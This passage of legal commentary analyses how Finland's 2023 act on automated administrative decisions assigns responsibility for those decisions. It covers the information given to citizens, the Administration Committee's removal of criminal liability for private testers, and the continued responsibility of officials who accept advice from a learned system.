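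The 2023 act's model still resembles the indirect accountability that the Constitutional Law Committee rejected in the immigration bill, since people answer for the procedure and not for each decision. The main difference seems to be that the act sets out the duties itself, whereas the bill described the responsible experts only in its explanatory text.

Citizens get less information about who is responsible than Koulu and colleagues proposed. Unlike other administrative decisions, an automated decision does not have to name a person who can give further information. It must state where to find the decision that put the procedure into use. The authority publishes that earlier decision on its website, including who made it. The act does not require the authority to publish the names of the people responsible for quality, so an applicant may have to request the documents to find out who they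 are.

These duties do not extend to the supplier's programmer. The government had proposed letting private companies help with testing and technical repairs, with the people doing that work criminally liable as officials. Parliament's Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) removed the provision in its report, *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*. It reasoned that the authority only has to ensure quality and the correction of errors, and that a private tester's report resembles an expert opinion, which does not bind the authority. Final responsibility therefore stays with the authority, but an official may have to answer for accepting a test report they lack the skill to challenge.

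The requirement for written rules prevents learned systems from making the final decision, but the Administration Committee noted that it does not restrict AI that assists the person preparing a case. Chapter 6 a does not apply when an official checks and approves the result, so an authority can use a learned system for advice without naming anyone under that chapter as responsible for the system's quality. If the advice is wrong, the official who accepted it is still responsible under section 118.
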